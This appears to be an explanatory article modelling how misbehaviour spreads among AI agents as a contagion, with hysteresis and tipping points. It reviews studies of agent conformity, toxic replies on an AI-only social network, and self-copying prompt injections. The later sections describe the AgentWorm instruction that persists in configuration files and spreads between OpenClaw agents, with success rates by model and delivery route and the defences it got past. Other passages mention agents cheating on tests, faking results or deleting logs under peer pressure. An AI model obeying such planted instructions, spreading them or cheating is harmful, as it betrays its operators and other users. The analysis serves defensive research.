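When agents also err on their own, the clean state is no longer absorbing. New cases appear at rate h even when prevalence is zero, so the population settles at a low but positive prevalence. In Wu and colleagues' model, if the reproduction number β is below 1, a case in a nearly clean population leads to a chain of 1/(1 − β) cases on average, including itself. At β = 0.8 the chain averages five cases, so with h = 0.001 the low prevalence is about 0.5%.

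As h increases, pairs of affected agents meet clean ones more often, and prevalence grows faster than h. When h reaches 0.0087 per recovery time, prevalence is 9% and the low-prevalence state meets the tipping prevalence. For any larger h, neither exists, and prevalence climbs to about 46% even though nobody has introduced an outbreak and the transmission rates have not changed. Without reinforcement, prevalence at the same h would be below 4%.

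If recovery takes ten minutes, h = 0.0087 means that a clean agent goes wrong on its own about once every 19 hours. The 0–5% harm that Wu and colleagues measured on ordinary tasks can't be used to estimate h, partly because 20 tasks per model are too few to detect such a low rate.

Reducing h again doesn't reverse the jump. At β = 0.8, which is above the persistence threshold, an established outbreak sustains itself even with h = 0. If a developer retrained the agents after the jump so that they never originated the behaviour, but left their response to peers unchanged, 44% of a large population would still be affected. The same retraining before the jump would have eliminated the behaviour.

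A finite population can also tip while h is below 0.0087. Assaf and Meerson show that the time to switch between two metastable states follows the same kind of formula as the time to extinction. With h = 0.005, prevalence in a population of 1,000 agents would stay near 3% for roughly 6,000 recovery times, or six weeks, before a chance fluctuation carried it past the tipping point of 16%. An operator who looked for a recent change to explain the outbreak would not find one.

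### The cusp where bistability ends

Origination narrows the bistable range. With γ = 2.25, its limits are:

| Origination rate h | Low-prevalence state disappears above | Established outbreak collapses below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | β = 1.00 | β = 0.75 |
| 0.001 | β = 0.93 | β = 0.75 |
| 0.01 | β = 0.79 | β = 0.72 |
| 0.02 | β = 0.71 | β = 0.69 |
| 0.03 | no jump | no jump |

Both limits fall as h rises, but the upper one falls faster, because agents that err on their own do much of the work of starting an outbreak. The two limits meet at h ≈ 0.030 and β ≈ 0.65. On a chart of β against h, the bistable region narrows to a sharp point there, called a *cusp*. Beyond it, prevalence still rises steeply with β, but it passes through the same values when β comes down again. For γ between 1 and 3.375, the cusp lies at

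h = (∛γ − 1)³ and β = 3γ^(2/3) − 2γ.

An absence of hysteresis at high h is hardly reassuring. At the cusp itself, 24% of the agents are affected.

The cusp can also arise with other forms of reinforcement. In the general model of Böttcher and colleagues, individuals can fail spontaneously as well as through their neighbours. If one failed neighbour is enough to cause a failure, spontaneous failures only blur the onset threshold, and prevalence rises smoothly from a low level. If it takes two or more, there is always a bistable region that ends in a cusp.

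Böttcher and colleagues' results complicate an obvious safety measure, training agents to give in only when many of their peers misbehave. In their example, where each individual has ten neighbours, the bistable region grows as more failed neighbours are needed to make an individual fail. They warn that delaying individual failures in this way may make the whole system more prone to abrupt, uncontrollable transitions. Such training could still be worthwhile, since it makes a small outbreak less likely to take hold, but the operator would need to watch for a large one.

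They also simulated a network of 256 individuals with four neighbours each. Inside the bistable region, the network switched at random between low and high prevalence. Spontaneous failures could restart an outbreak after it had ended. A mid-sized population of agents that sometimes err on their own could behave the same way, with outbreaks that appear and disappear while all the rates stay constant.

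### Why simulations add a little origination

A simulated population with an absorbing clean state can't trace a full hysteresis loop, because raising transmission has no effect once the outbreak has collapsed. The operator in the earlier examples solved this by introducing a few affected agents at every step. Simulations commonly use a very small h for the same purpose. Assis and Copelli kept h below 1/N, so that fewer than one individual in the population became active spontaneously per unit of time. *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states* (2015) describes an alternative, which is to return a run to a state with some activity when it is about to reach the absorbing state.

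Basu, Basu and Mohanty (2010), in *Discontinuous Absorbing State Transition in (1+1) Dimension*, used a small h to look for hysteresis in a one-dimensional model. They simulated a row of 1,000 sites with 1,024 channels between each pair of neighbours. Each channel had a valve at each end and could carry activity only if both were open. Their theory predicted that activity would spread once each site had more than 32 open valves, the square root of 1,024.

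With a spontaneous rate of 10⁻⁵, activity fell sharply when the number of open valves dropped to just below the threshold, and jumped back when the number returned to its earlier value. Closing valves and then reopening them, one at a time, produced a hysteresis loop. Waiting 30 time steps after each change instead of 10 made the loop smaller.

This is weak evidence that hysteresis would remain after the system had settled. In the model, one active neighbour is enough to activate a site, as in any simple contagion. The jump occurs because, when there are very many channels, the probability that at least one is open rises abruptly at the threshold. The simulations also used only two waiting times, so they can't show whether the loop would eventually vanish.

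Takeuchi (2007), in *Scaling of hysteresis loops at phase transitions into a quasiabsorbing state*, showed that a hysteresis loop can appear without a discontinuous transition. He simulated a simple contagion on a grid of 256 by 256 sites, with about one spontaneous case per hundred time steps across the whole grid. When transmission rose, the outbreak began late because transmission passed the threshold well before a spontaneous case happened to take hold. There was no such delay when transmission fell. Changing transmission ten times more slowly made the loop about four times narrower, and in the limit of very slow changes it disappeared.

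Assis and Copelli used this result to check their own loops. On a three-dimensional grid, the loop shrank towards zero as they waited longer when reinforcement was weak, but approached a positive width when it was strong. They confirmed the loop under strong reinforcement by holding transmission constant and varying the starting prevalence. Runs that started low died out, while those that started high stayed active. In one dimension they found no clear jump even with strong reinforcement. *Nature of phase transitions in a probabilistic cellular automaton* suggests a similar limit in another one-dimensional model, where adding a little noise removes the phase transition but leaves metastable states that can last a long time.

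## Do AI agents follow their peers strongly enough to produce hysteresis?

Agents built on some language models follow their peers strongly enough to produce hysteresis in some opinions, but it is much less certain that they do so for unsafe actions. Some researchers measure how an agent's behaviour changes as more of its peers adopt an opinion or action, which shows whether there is reinforcement. Others test for hysteresis directly by starting the same population from different states and checking whether it settles into different final states.

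### Fifty agents and two opinions

The most direct evidence comes from De Marzo and colleagues, who simulated populations of 50 agents that each supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". All agents in a population ran on the same language model. At each step the program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Nothing in the prompt told the agent to agree with the others. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, and they got new random names at every step, so none could build a reputation.

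The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political but a few as harmless as cats and dogs. For each combination, the researchers measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at different levels of support among the others. Almost all the results fitted the same formula:

P(m) = ½{tanh[k(m + b)] + 1}.

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so it runs from −1 to 1. The *conformity* k measures how sharply an agent responds to the majority. The *bias* b measures its own leaning: the agent is equally likely to give either answer when m = −b. (The paper calls these two quantities β and h, which here already stand for the transmission rate and the rate of spontaneous origination.)

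The curve is S-shaped, and its lower part shows reinforcement. Suppose k = 2 and b = 0.2, so that agents lean towards the first opinion. An agent then picks the second opinion 0.8% of the time if no other agent supports it, 1.8% if a tenth of the others do, and 3.9% if a fifth do. Doubling the support from 10% to 20% roughly triples the increase over the 0.8% baseline, from 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, whereas in a simple contagion the increase would only double.

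Peers also affect how easily an agent gives up an opinion. In the SIS model, affected agents recover at the same rate however many others are affected. Here each agent answers again whenever its turn comes, so an agent that holds the second opinion rarely switches back while most of the others hold it too. This makes an established majority harder to dislodge.

### When both majorities are stable

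A population stops changing when the share of agents that hold an opinion equals the probability that an agent picks it, which means that

m = tanh[k(m + b)].

This equation has either one solution or three. With three, the outer two are stable and the middle one is the tipping point between them. At the edge of the bistable region, two solutions merge, and there the curve on the right has the same slope as the line on the left, which is 1. The slope of the curve at a solution is k(1 − m²), so the merger happens at m = ±√(1 − 1/k). Putting this value back into the equation gives the boundary. Both majorities are stable if k is above 1 and

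|b| < √(1 − 1/k) − (1/k) artanh √(1 − 1/k).

For k = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its inverse hyperbolic tangent is 0.881, so the bias must be smaller than 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The stronger the conformity, the more bias it can override:

| Conformity k | Largest bias with two stable majorities | How often an agent with this bias picks its preferred opinion when the others are evenly split |
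|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | – |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

The last column shows that a test with evenly divided peers can reveal little about how a population will behave. With a conformity of 3, agents might choose the safer of two opinions nine times out of ten in such a test, yet a population of them could remain stuck on the less safe one.

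De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned when it settles on the opinion opposite to the one it would reach from an even start. The term does not refer to human values, so a population that leans towards dogs but settles on cats would count. More than 60% of the opinion pairs lay inside the bistable region for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

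Under the fitted rule, an opinion that agents lean against can take over by itself only if more than half of them already hold it. These populations are less fragile in this respect than the example with γ = 2.25, where an outbreak could grow once it affected a fifth of the agents. With k = 2 and b = 0.2, the tipping point is 71%. Support for the disfavoured opinion settles at 94% if it starts above that point and at about 1% if it starts below. In a large population, one agent changing its opinion would almost never start a takeover, so the danger comes from events that turn many agents at once or make a minority look like a majority.

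### Adding stubborn agents and taking them away

A group of agents that never change their minds can create such an event. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 of these stubborn agents, all supporting "biological sex classification", to a population of 50 Gemma agents that had settled on "gender self-identification". The population switched, and the 50 original agents kept the new opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. The researchers also tested renewable against non-renewable energy, a pair outside the bistable region, with 225 stubborn agents. The population moved while these were present but returned to its original opinion after they left.

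A minority of stubborn agents can tip the population, because they influence every update and never convert. With k = 2 and b = 0.2, the paper's formula for the tipping point gives about 20 stubborn agents for a population of 50. In some cases studied, fewer than 10% were enough.

This experiment tests one of the four ways to remove a failure mode, which is to remove the original source. The stubborn agents caused the switch, and removing them did not reverse it. It does not test a partial cut in transmission, which would mean making the agents less conformist after the switch and measuring how far conformity had to fall before they switched back.

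The researchers also drew a hysteresis loop for the Gemma agents by gradually changing the number of stubborn agents, from 30 supporting one opinion to 30 supporting the other and back. At most of these stages, they let the population settle for 50 steps and then measured it over 25 more. Elsewhere in the paper, a step is one agent's update. If it means the same here, about 36% of the 50 agents would not have updated during the settling period.

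A sweep this fast can produce a loop without bistability, because the population lags behind each change. For example, agents with no bias and a conformity of 0.9 have only one stable state, an even split. Without stubborn agents, though, a majority among them would still have 86% of its margin after 75 updates. The loop alone is therefore weak evidence of bistability. The sweep would be much more convincing if a step meant a full round of 50 updates.

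Runs without a sweep give better evidence. For each of the nine models, the researchers picked 20 opinion pairs and ran ten simulations per pair, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculated boundary separated the pairs for which the population stayed on that side from those for which it returned to the favoured side. In the gender example, they also tried seven starting points with 25 runs each. Populations that began evenly split always moved to "gender self-identification". When 70% began on the other side, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, nearly all stayed there. These runs differed only in their starting state, so they show dependence on the past without relying on the speed of a sweep.

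Chance limits how long such a state can last among only 50 agents. With k = 2 and b = 0.2, the disfavoured majority would last roughly a hundred rounds, where a round gives each agent one turn on average. With 1,000 agents, it would last about 10¹⁸ rounds. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, fitted conformity stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while fitted bias tended to shrink, and both trends favour bistability.

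### From opinions to unsafe actions

Even in a unanimous group, each agent has a small chance of giving the other answer. New cases can therefore always appear, unlike in the contagion models with an absorbing clean state. The agents follow the same rule as the fully connected Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which no state is absorbing. These spontaneous cases matter little for hysteresis, which can survive a low rate of them, but they mean that the experiment cannot show whether a clean population would stay clean.

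Generalising from opinions to actions is a bigger problem. An agent giving an opinion only names it in square brackets, and either answer is usually acceptable. Faking a test result or deleting a log conflicts with what developers train models to do, so models may have a much stronger bias against it. The two Claude models that never cheated in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues would be far outside the bistable region for that behaviour. But DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating depended heavily on the peer's message, so peers can strongly affect whether some models act unsafely. The experiment used a single scripted peer, however, so it can't show whether three peers would have more than three times the effect of one.

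How much agents can see of their peers' behaviour also matters. The agents in the simulations saw all 49 current opinions and almost nothing else. An agent fixing a bug sees its instructions, the code, and perhaps a few messages from colleagues, so it may never learn how common a practice is. It also remembers its earlier work within a session, whereas the simulated agents started afresh at each turn.

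The S-shape seems robust. It appeared with five wordings of the prompt and at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.) But the fitted values shifted with the wording, enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary, so an operator who measures conformity with one prompt could not assume that the result holds for another.

More capable models may follow their peers more strongly. Within each of three model families, the larger model usually conformed more, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen 2.5. All nine models answered with little or no reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents that think before answering would follow the majority less.

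### Agents with four neighbours

A second study found that agents hardly followed their peers. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini or Mistral 7B) on a square grid with up to 35 agents per side. Every agent held the state "yes" or "no". On its turn, it saw only the states of its four nearest neighbours and answered the question "What state would you like to have?"

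De Nobili used the recorded answers to estimate how much each agent's choice depended on its neighbours and how much on a built-in preference for one of the words. The preference mattered more in all three models. Agents running Llama at the lowest temperature followed their neighbours most closely, but under the fitted rule, even they would answer "yes" about 94% of the time when all four neighbours say "no".

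The rule has the same S-shape as the one for 50 agents, so the estimates can be converted. At that temperature, Llama's conformity is about 1.4 and its bias is about 2. With a conformity of 1.4, a fully connected population is bistable only if the bias is below 0.11. When the bias is above 1, an agent is more likely to choose the option it favours even if all its neighbours choose the other. Phi-4 Mini's conformity was close to zero, and Mistral's estimates convert to roughly 0.4 to 0.8, which is too low for two stable majorities even without bias.

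As the temperature rose, Llama and Phi-4 Mini went from near-unanimous agreement to disorder. This was a *crossover* rather than a phase transition. Agreement faded because randomness weakened the models' built-in preference, and no collective effect was needed. De Nobili tested for a phase transition by measuring how quickly the largest fluctuations grew with the width of the grid. At an Ising-type transition, they grow as a power law with exponent 1.75, regardless of the model. The measured exponents were 1.02 for Llama, 1.75 for Phi-4 Mini and 2.01 for Mistral. Phi-4 Mini's match was a coincidence, since its agents practically ignored one another.

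The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both, and it was among the least conformist of the nine models in the earlier experiment, where it showed no bistability on the gender question. The grid experiment gave agents no topic, so they only had to choose which word to say, and a preference for "yes" could easily outweigh the influence of four neighbours. Together, the results suggest that bistability depends on the model and the question, and that near-unanimous agreement doesn't prove that agents influence each other, because they may all have the same bias.

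### Debates that amplify a bias

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) examined whether this turns a weak individual bias into a strong collective one. In one task, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano put together stock portfolios, and the bias was the share of US companies in them. In another, six agents judged pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the bias was a preference for answers from their own model.

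At a temperature of 0.1, the agents reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and 1.4, members' initial biases affected the group less. The final bias changed sharply over a narrow range of temperatures. At low temperatures, where the groups were more biased, groups of judges agreed less often with human ratings and groups of investors earned lower returns.

Okawa explains this with the same equation for the majority, with temperature as the source of noise. Without bias, collective agreement appears when conformity divided by temperature passes 1. In groups of three to ten agents, the theory predicts a gradual change instead of a sharp transition, and the results of the controlled experiments matched this prediction. Groups that mixed different kinds of agents changed even more gradually and were less prone to a biased consensus.

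These debates show that agents conform enough to amplify a leaning they already have, but such amplification does not require two stable states. A group with a slight preference for US stocks can end with a strong one even if every starting split of opinion leads to the same final split. To test for hysteresis, a researcher would have to start the group with a large majority against its bias and see whether the majority lasted. Raising the temperature after a consensus has formed and then lowering it again would not be enough, because the original bias could produce the same consensus again.

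### Group size and hidden second states

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents play a coordination game in which they met in random pairs and each named one of two words. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. Once all the agents' memories contain only the same word, the population has reached a consensus that the authors treat as absorbing, meaning that the population does not leave it.

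Running thousands of language-model agents would have been expensive, so the researchers simulated them. They first obtained each model's probability of choosing each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. They did this for four models and eleven pairs of words.

Larger groups were more predictable. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and effectively 100% with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Some groups settled on the word their members did not initially prefer. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

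A population can have two stable states even if it always reaches the same one. Flint and colleagues calculated the stability of consensus on each word for an infinitely large population. For some combinations of model and words, only consensus on the stronger word was stable, but for others, consensus on either word was. Even in the second case, large populations always chose the stronger word because they began with empty memories, which leads to that word. By the same calculation, a large population that already agreed on the weaker word would keep using it.

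An operator who repeatedly launches clean populations could therefore see the same good outcome every time and never discover the second state. Testing larger populations would make that state harder to find, since chance would no longer push any run towards it. No simulation started a population on the weaker word and then checked whether it recovered, so this prediction rests on the stability calculation. The game also rewards agents for matching each other, so conforming is sensible there, while copying a colleague's unsafe shortcut might not be. Flint and colleagues note that a collective preference for a word differs from misalignment with human values.

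*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on choices with payoffs. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One payment increased the closer an agent stood to position 12, another rewarded agents for standing at position 0, and a small bonus went to agents that stood with their neighbours. Qian preregistered the prediction that the population would respond smoothly to changes in the first two payments.

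The population responded in steps as the payments changed. When the payment at position 0 was larger than the highest payment elsewhere, all agents ended at position 0 in every run. When the highest payment elsewhere was clearly larger, they gathered at or near the position that offered it. When the two were similar, runs with identical payments could end in different places. Qian concludes that interventions on such populations either switch them from one stable state to another or do nothing.

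This is the behaviour expected near two stable states, and it involved actions with consequences inside the game. But agents that ignored each other would also jump at the point where one option's payoff became higher. The runs with mixed outcomes are more informative, although the direct bonus for standing together could explain them. Payoffs also stayed fixed within each run. Testing for hysteresis would require changing them after the agents had gathered and checking whether the agents moved at the same point in both directions.

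### Agents that exchange arguments

Most of these experiments reduced communication to a list of choices. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange short messages with reasons. They simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents over eight rounds, using four small models. The agents answered mathematics problems or responded to political statements, and each had its own expertise or personality. Some pairs of agents were friendly and others unfriendly, and each agent received its messages sorted into those two groups.

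An agent's next opinion again fitted an S-shaped function of its neighbours' opinions when the researchers let friendly and unfriendly neighbours have different effects. The fitted rule predicted opinions on new questions and new kinds of networks. It also worked for communities of 64 agents that mixed the more advanced GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The researchers then ran the fitted rule at different levels of noise to find the critical level, below which a community forms strong opinions and keeps them. All four models were below this level on both kinds of question. Agents in the experiments did become more convinced over time, and most communities moved towards either consensus or a split between two groups with firm opinions.

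Strong conviction did not always preserve the initial majority, which was lost or reversed in around one community in nine in the settings where this was most common. On mathematics problems, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Under the fitted rule, this happened because agents with the correct answer influenced their friends more than agents with a wrong one did.

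Arguments could help reverse contagious misbehaviour or help spread it. If the safe course is also easier to defend, a few unaffected agents might persuade an affected population to return to it. But agents can also give persuasive reasons for an unsafe shortcut, such as the claim that everybody cheats on broken tests. The mathematics problems had checkable answers, which gave the correct side an advantage that the safe side may lack in a dispute about acceptable practice.

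These results are weaker evidence of reinforcement than the curves measured on 50 agents. El and colleagues assumed an S-shaped response and estimated its parameters. The fitted response's accuracy shows that the assumption is useful, but they did not compare it with a response that grows in proportion to the number of affected neighbours. Two lasting majorities are possible below the critical level, but a strong enough individual leaning can still eliminate one. The communities started from whatever opinions the agents formed alone, so the experiment did not test whether a community pushed into the opposite majority would stay there.

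### Adoption thresholds

If agents adopt a behaviour only once a certain share of their peers have, these thresholds determine how it spreads. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2026) estimated such thresholds for five language models and compared them with those of people. The models played human participants from an earlier study and chose between energy policies or between messaging apps. Each option came with a list of features and the percentage of peers who already supported or used it.

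The models needed less support from others than people did. In the energy experiment, peer support accounted for 13% of the total importance people gave to all features, compared with 51% for GPT-3.5 and about 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5 mini gave it slightly less weight, at 12%, but its thresholds were still lower than people's on average. Feng and colleagues then simulated networks of people and agents. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of a network, 2.2 times as many members switched to a new messaging app as in a network of only people.

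Peer influence can be strong without reinforcement, in which several adopters have more effect together than separately. When agents have different thresholds, the share willing to adopt at a given prevalence is the share whose threshold is at or below it. Reinforcement occurs if that share rises slowly at first and then quickly. The models' thresholds were mostly near the low end, so the share would rise quickly at first and then level off. For an agent with 20 contacts and a threshold of 5%, one adopter is enough. Such a contagion would start easily, as in the simple model, and its clean state would be less likely to be stable against small outbreaks.

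The method limits this conclusion because it assumed that each additional percentage point of peer support adds the same amount to an option's appeal. The experiment was therefore not designed to detect a group effect that appears only when several peers agree. The simulations provide no evidence about hysteresis, because nobody who had adopted ever stopped. Adopting a new messaging app is also very different from taking an unsafe action.

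### Toxic replies on a social network for AI agents

The best data on a harmful behaviour outside the laboratory come from Chirper.ai, a social network where AI agents write all the posts and comments. Human users describe each agent's character, and the agent then acts on its own. In *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara (2026) traced the histories of about 75,000 agents to see whether toxic posts led to toxic comments. They counted a text as toxic if an automatic classifier scored it among the most toxic 10% on the platform.

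The records do not show what an agent read, so the researchers counted only the posts on which it commented. The more toxic posts an agent had commented on, the more likely it was to have written at least a certain number of toxic comments itself. This likelihood rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Beyond about 50 toxic posts, practically every agent had reached that number of toxic comments.

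A flattening curve is not evidence of reinforcement, since a simple contagion would also produce one. If each toxic post independently had a 5% chance of turning an agent, 40% of agents would have turned after 10 posts, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. Later posts would seem to have less effect only because fewer agents were left to turn. The curve also combines thousands of agents with different characters. Those that turn easily do so early, which would flatten the curve further and could conceal reinforcement within individual agents.

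Something other than influence may explain part of the rise. Every counted post is one the agent answered, so an agent with more exposure has also written more comments and had more chances to be toxic. The probability also rose with the number of harmless posts, though less than with toxic ones. An agent with an aggressive character might also seek out aggressive posts. To separate influence from selection, a researcher would have to randomize which posts each agent sees.

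Much of the toxicity was spontaneous, appearing in comments under harmless posts. The agents that wrote such comments most often tended to respond least to toxic posts. Filtering incoming posts would therefore do little to stop some of the most toxic agents, which could restart the behaviour after every other agent had recovered.

The audit could not show whether agents recover, because its curves record whether an agent has ever crossed the line and so can only rise. Coppolillo and colleagues leave it to future work to test for hysteresis by following agents through a period of harmless exposure. Nearly half of the content came from Nous-Capybara and about a third from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both are older models, so newer agents might respond differently.

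## Do copied prompt injections and inherited unsafe plans need repeated exposure?

Copied prompt injections and inherited unsafe plans usually don't need repeated exposure to spread. In the experiments so far, contact with one affected agent, or with one unfinished piece of its work, was enough to make a large share of clean agents misbehave. Misbehaviour that spreads this easily fits the simple contagion model, in which prevalence grows continuously from zero and an outbreak ends at the same transmission rate at which it began. The evidence for this is stronger for copied prompt injections than for inherited plans. None of these experiments measured the combined effect of two or three affected agents.

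### How persuasive a second agent would have to be

Suppose agents work in threads of three. A clean agent adopts the behaviour with probability q₁ if one of its two partners is affected and with probability q₂ if both are. If the partners act independently, q₂ is 1 − (1 − q₁)², which is slightly less than twice q₁. Hysteresis requires q₂ to be much higher than that.

To see how much higher, let each agent join g threads per recovery time. At prevalence ρ, exactly one partner is affected with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), and both are with probability ρ². A clean agent therefore becomes affected at the rate

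g[2ρ(1 − ρ)q₁ + ρ²q₂] = 2gq₁ρ + g(q₂ − 2q₁)ρ².

This has the same form as the reinforcement model, with β = 2gq₁ and γ = g(q₂ − 2q₁). The transition is discontinuous if γ is above 1 when β is exactly 1. At β = 1, g equals 1/(2q₁), so the condition becomes

q₂ > 4q₁.

When a clean agent has two partners, extra transmission in groups can produce hysteresis only if two affected partners are more than four times as likely to turn it as one (q₂ > 4q₁). This is impossible once q₁ reaches 25%, because q₂ cannot exceed 100%. The required factor falls to 3 when the clean agent has three partners and is close to 2 when it has many. If one affected agent turns a clean one at least half the time, k affected agents can never be more than k times as likely to turn it, so extra transmission cannot produce hysteresis at any group size.

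The number of exposures here is the number of affected agents, regardless of how many messages each one sends. An agent that repeatedly presses another until it gives in still counts as one exposure.

### Self-copying prompts and images in 2024

The first demonstrations of self-copying payloads date from 2024. Morris II, which targeted AI email assistants, and Prompt Infection both used text. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues instead placed an image in the memory of one simulated agent, and it spread as the agents chatted in pairs.

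*Agent Smith* also has an equation for the spread. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair asks a question while the other answers. The image passes from the agent that asks to the agent that answers. If a is the probability that a clean agent becomes affected by such a contact, and r is the probability that an affected agent recovers during a round, the prevalence changes as

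dρ/dt = ½aρ(1 − ρ) − rρ.

The factor of one half is there because a carrier asks the question only half the time. The outbreak grows if a is above 2r and settles at a prevalence of 1 − 2r/a. If a is 2r or less, the outbreak dies out from any starting level. This is the SIS model with β = a/2r.

Such an outbreak can be very fast. If every contact succeeds and nobody recovers, the number of carriers at first grows by half each round, and a single carrier in a population of a million leads to a majority in 34 rounds. But the equation has no term for an agent that meets two carriers. Its transition is continuous because of that omission, so the equation is not evidence that real payloads lack reinforcement.

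### An agent worm in 2,250 trials

Much better measurements are now available. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a self-copying instruction on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active instances. In each trial, one affected agent contacted one clean agent on an isolated network. A trial counted as a success only if the clean agent stored the instruction, carried it out after a restart and then passed it on in an ordinary exchange.

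The instruction succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on MiniMax-M2.5. Every model was above 25%, the rate at which reinforcement becomes impossible in threads of three, and four of the five were above 50%, which rules it out in groups of any size. Each model's rate is an average over nine combinations of route and payload. In the least successful combinations the rate was 16%, so reinforcement from a second affected agent would still be possible.

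Attacks delivered through add-ons from a public marketplace succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework with more security checks.

A single trial could include up to three attempts, each a conversation of up to eight turns. Comparing the first attempt with the final result gives a rough test of whether persistence pays off:

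| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Expected from three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that repeated interaction weakens the models' defences, but the figures give little support for this. If resistance weakened with each attempt, the success rate over three attempts would be higher than the figure in the last column, but it was lower for all five models. An agent that had resisted once was more likely than average to resist again.

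The comparison doesn't rule out reinforcement either. It pools nine combinations, some of which nearly always worked at the first attempt while others rarely worked at all, and pooling such different combinations flattens a curve. The affected agent also tried again only if the instruction had not been stored, so a trial that failed at a later stage was not retried. All three attempts also came from the same sender, which is different from receiving the instruction once from each of three agents.

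### No recovery without outside help

An outbreak also depends on how long agents stay affected. Zhang and colleagues restarted affected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and the instruction was still stored at the end of every trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that an agent removes the instruction within five restarts is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. Agents carried out the stored instruction after 78–90% of restarts, depending on the route.

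Morris II was less persistent because, according to Zhang and colleagues, its prompts stopped spreading once an assistant no longer retrieved the email that contained them. The OpenClaw agents reread the instruction from a configuration file whenever they started, so a restart cleared the conversation but left the instruction in place. Misbehaviour that returns from such files after a reset is a separate problem from hysteresis.

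An outbreak of this worm could easily be mistaken for hysteresis, since prevalence among agents that never recover stays high even after transmission stops.

### Reproduction numbers of 21 to 32

Zhang and colleagues used the SIS model to project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five peers per interaction cycle and that 5% of affected agents become clean in each cycle. They took the probability of success from the trials, and converted it and the recovery probability into continuous rates:

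reproduction number = ln(1 + 5 × success rate) / −ln(1 − 0.05).

For Kimi-K2.5, with a success rate of 40%, this is 1.099/0.0513, or about 21. For MiniMax-M2.5 it is about 32.

To end an outbreak, an operator would have to bring the reproduction number below 1, which means stopping 95–97% of transmission (1 − 1/21 to 1 − 1/32). The projected long-run prevalence is also 95–97%, because the SIS model gives the same formula for both. The required reduction is in the continuous transmission rate. The success rate per contact would have to fall from between 40% and 84% to about 1%.

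The 5% recovery is an assumption, chosen to represent occasional cleaning by human operators. The experiment measured no recovery. Without cleaning, the reproduction number would have no upper limit, and any transmission would eventually affect the entire population. If operators cleaned half of the affected agents in every cycle, the worm would still settle at 37–58%. This result also depends on the assumption of five contacts per cycle. With one contact and the same cleaning, the worm would die out at the average success rate.

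Real outbreaks would probably be slower. The test agents had no other traffic to distract them, and no human could notice a suspicious request and step in. Zhang and colleagues expect distraction and human intervention to reduce success outside the laboratory. But even if they cut transmission by 90%, the reproduction number would fall from 21 to about 2, which is still high enough for an outbreak to grow.

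Some defences do less to stop the spread than they appear to. Adding the strongest published security instructions to the agents' own configuration lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% across four models. Under the projection's assumptions, however, this would only reduce the reproduction number from 28 to 20 and the long-run prevalence from 96% to 95%. Restricting the commands that agents could run stopped the harmful commands completely, but agents still passed the worm on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction. An operator who counted only harmful commands would have missed this spread. Confining all of an agent's file changes to a temporary environment did stop transmission in the tests, because no instruction could persist there.

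### Payloads that weaken with each rewording

The worm spread less well when agents had to write it out again. Zhang and colleagues followed 90 chains of up to five handovers. When the payload travelled as an add-on, 96% of handovers succeeded, and when it travelled as a web page, 86% did. In both cases, each agent passed on a reference to the same text. When agents had to reproduce the text in a message, 74% of handovers succeeded. With each rewording, the instructions became vaguer and lost some of their apparent authority, so an order from a coordinator might become a suggestion from a colleague.

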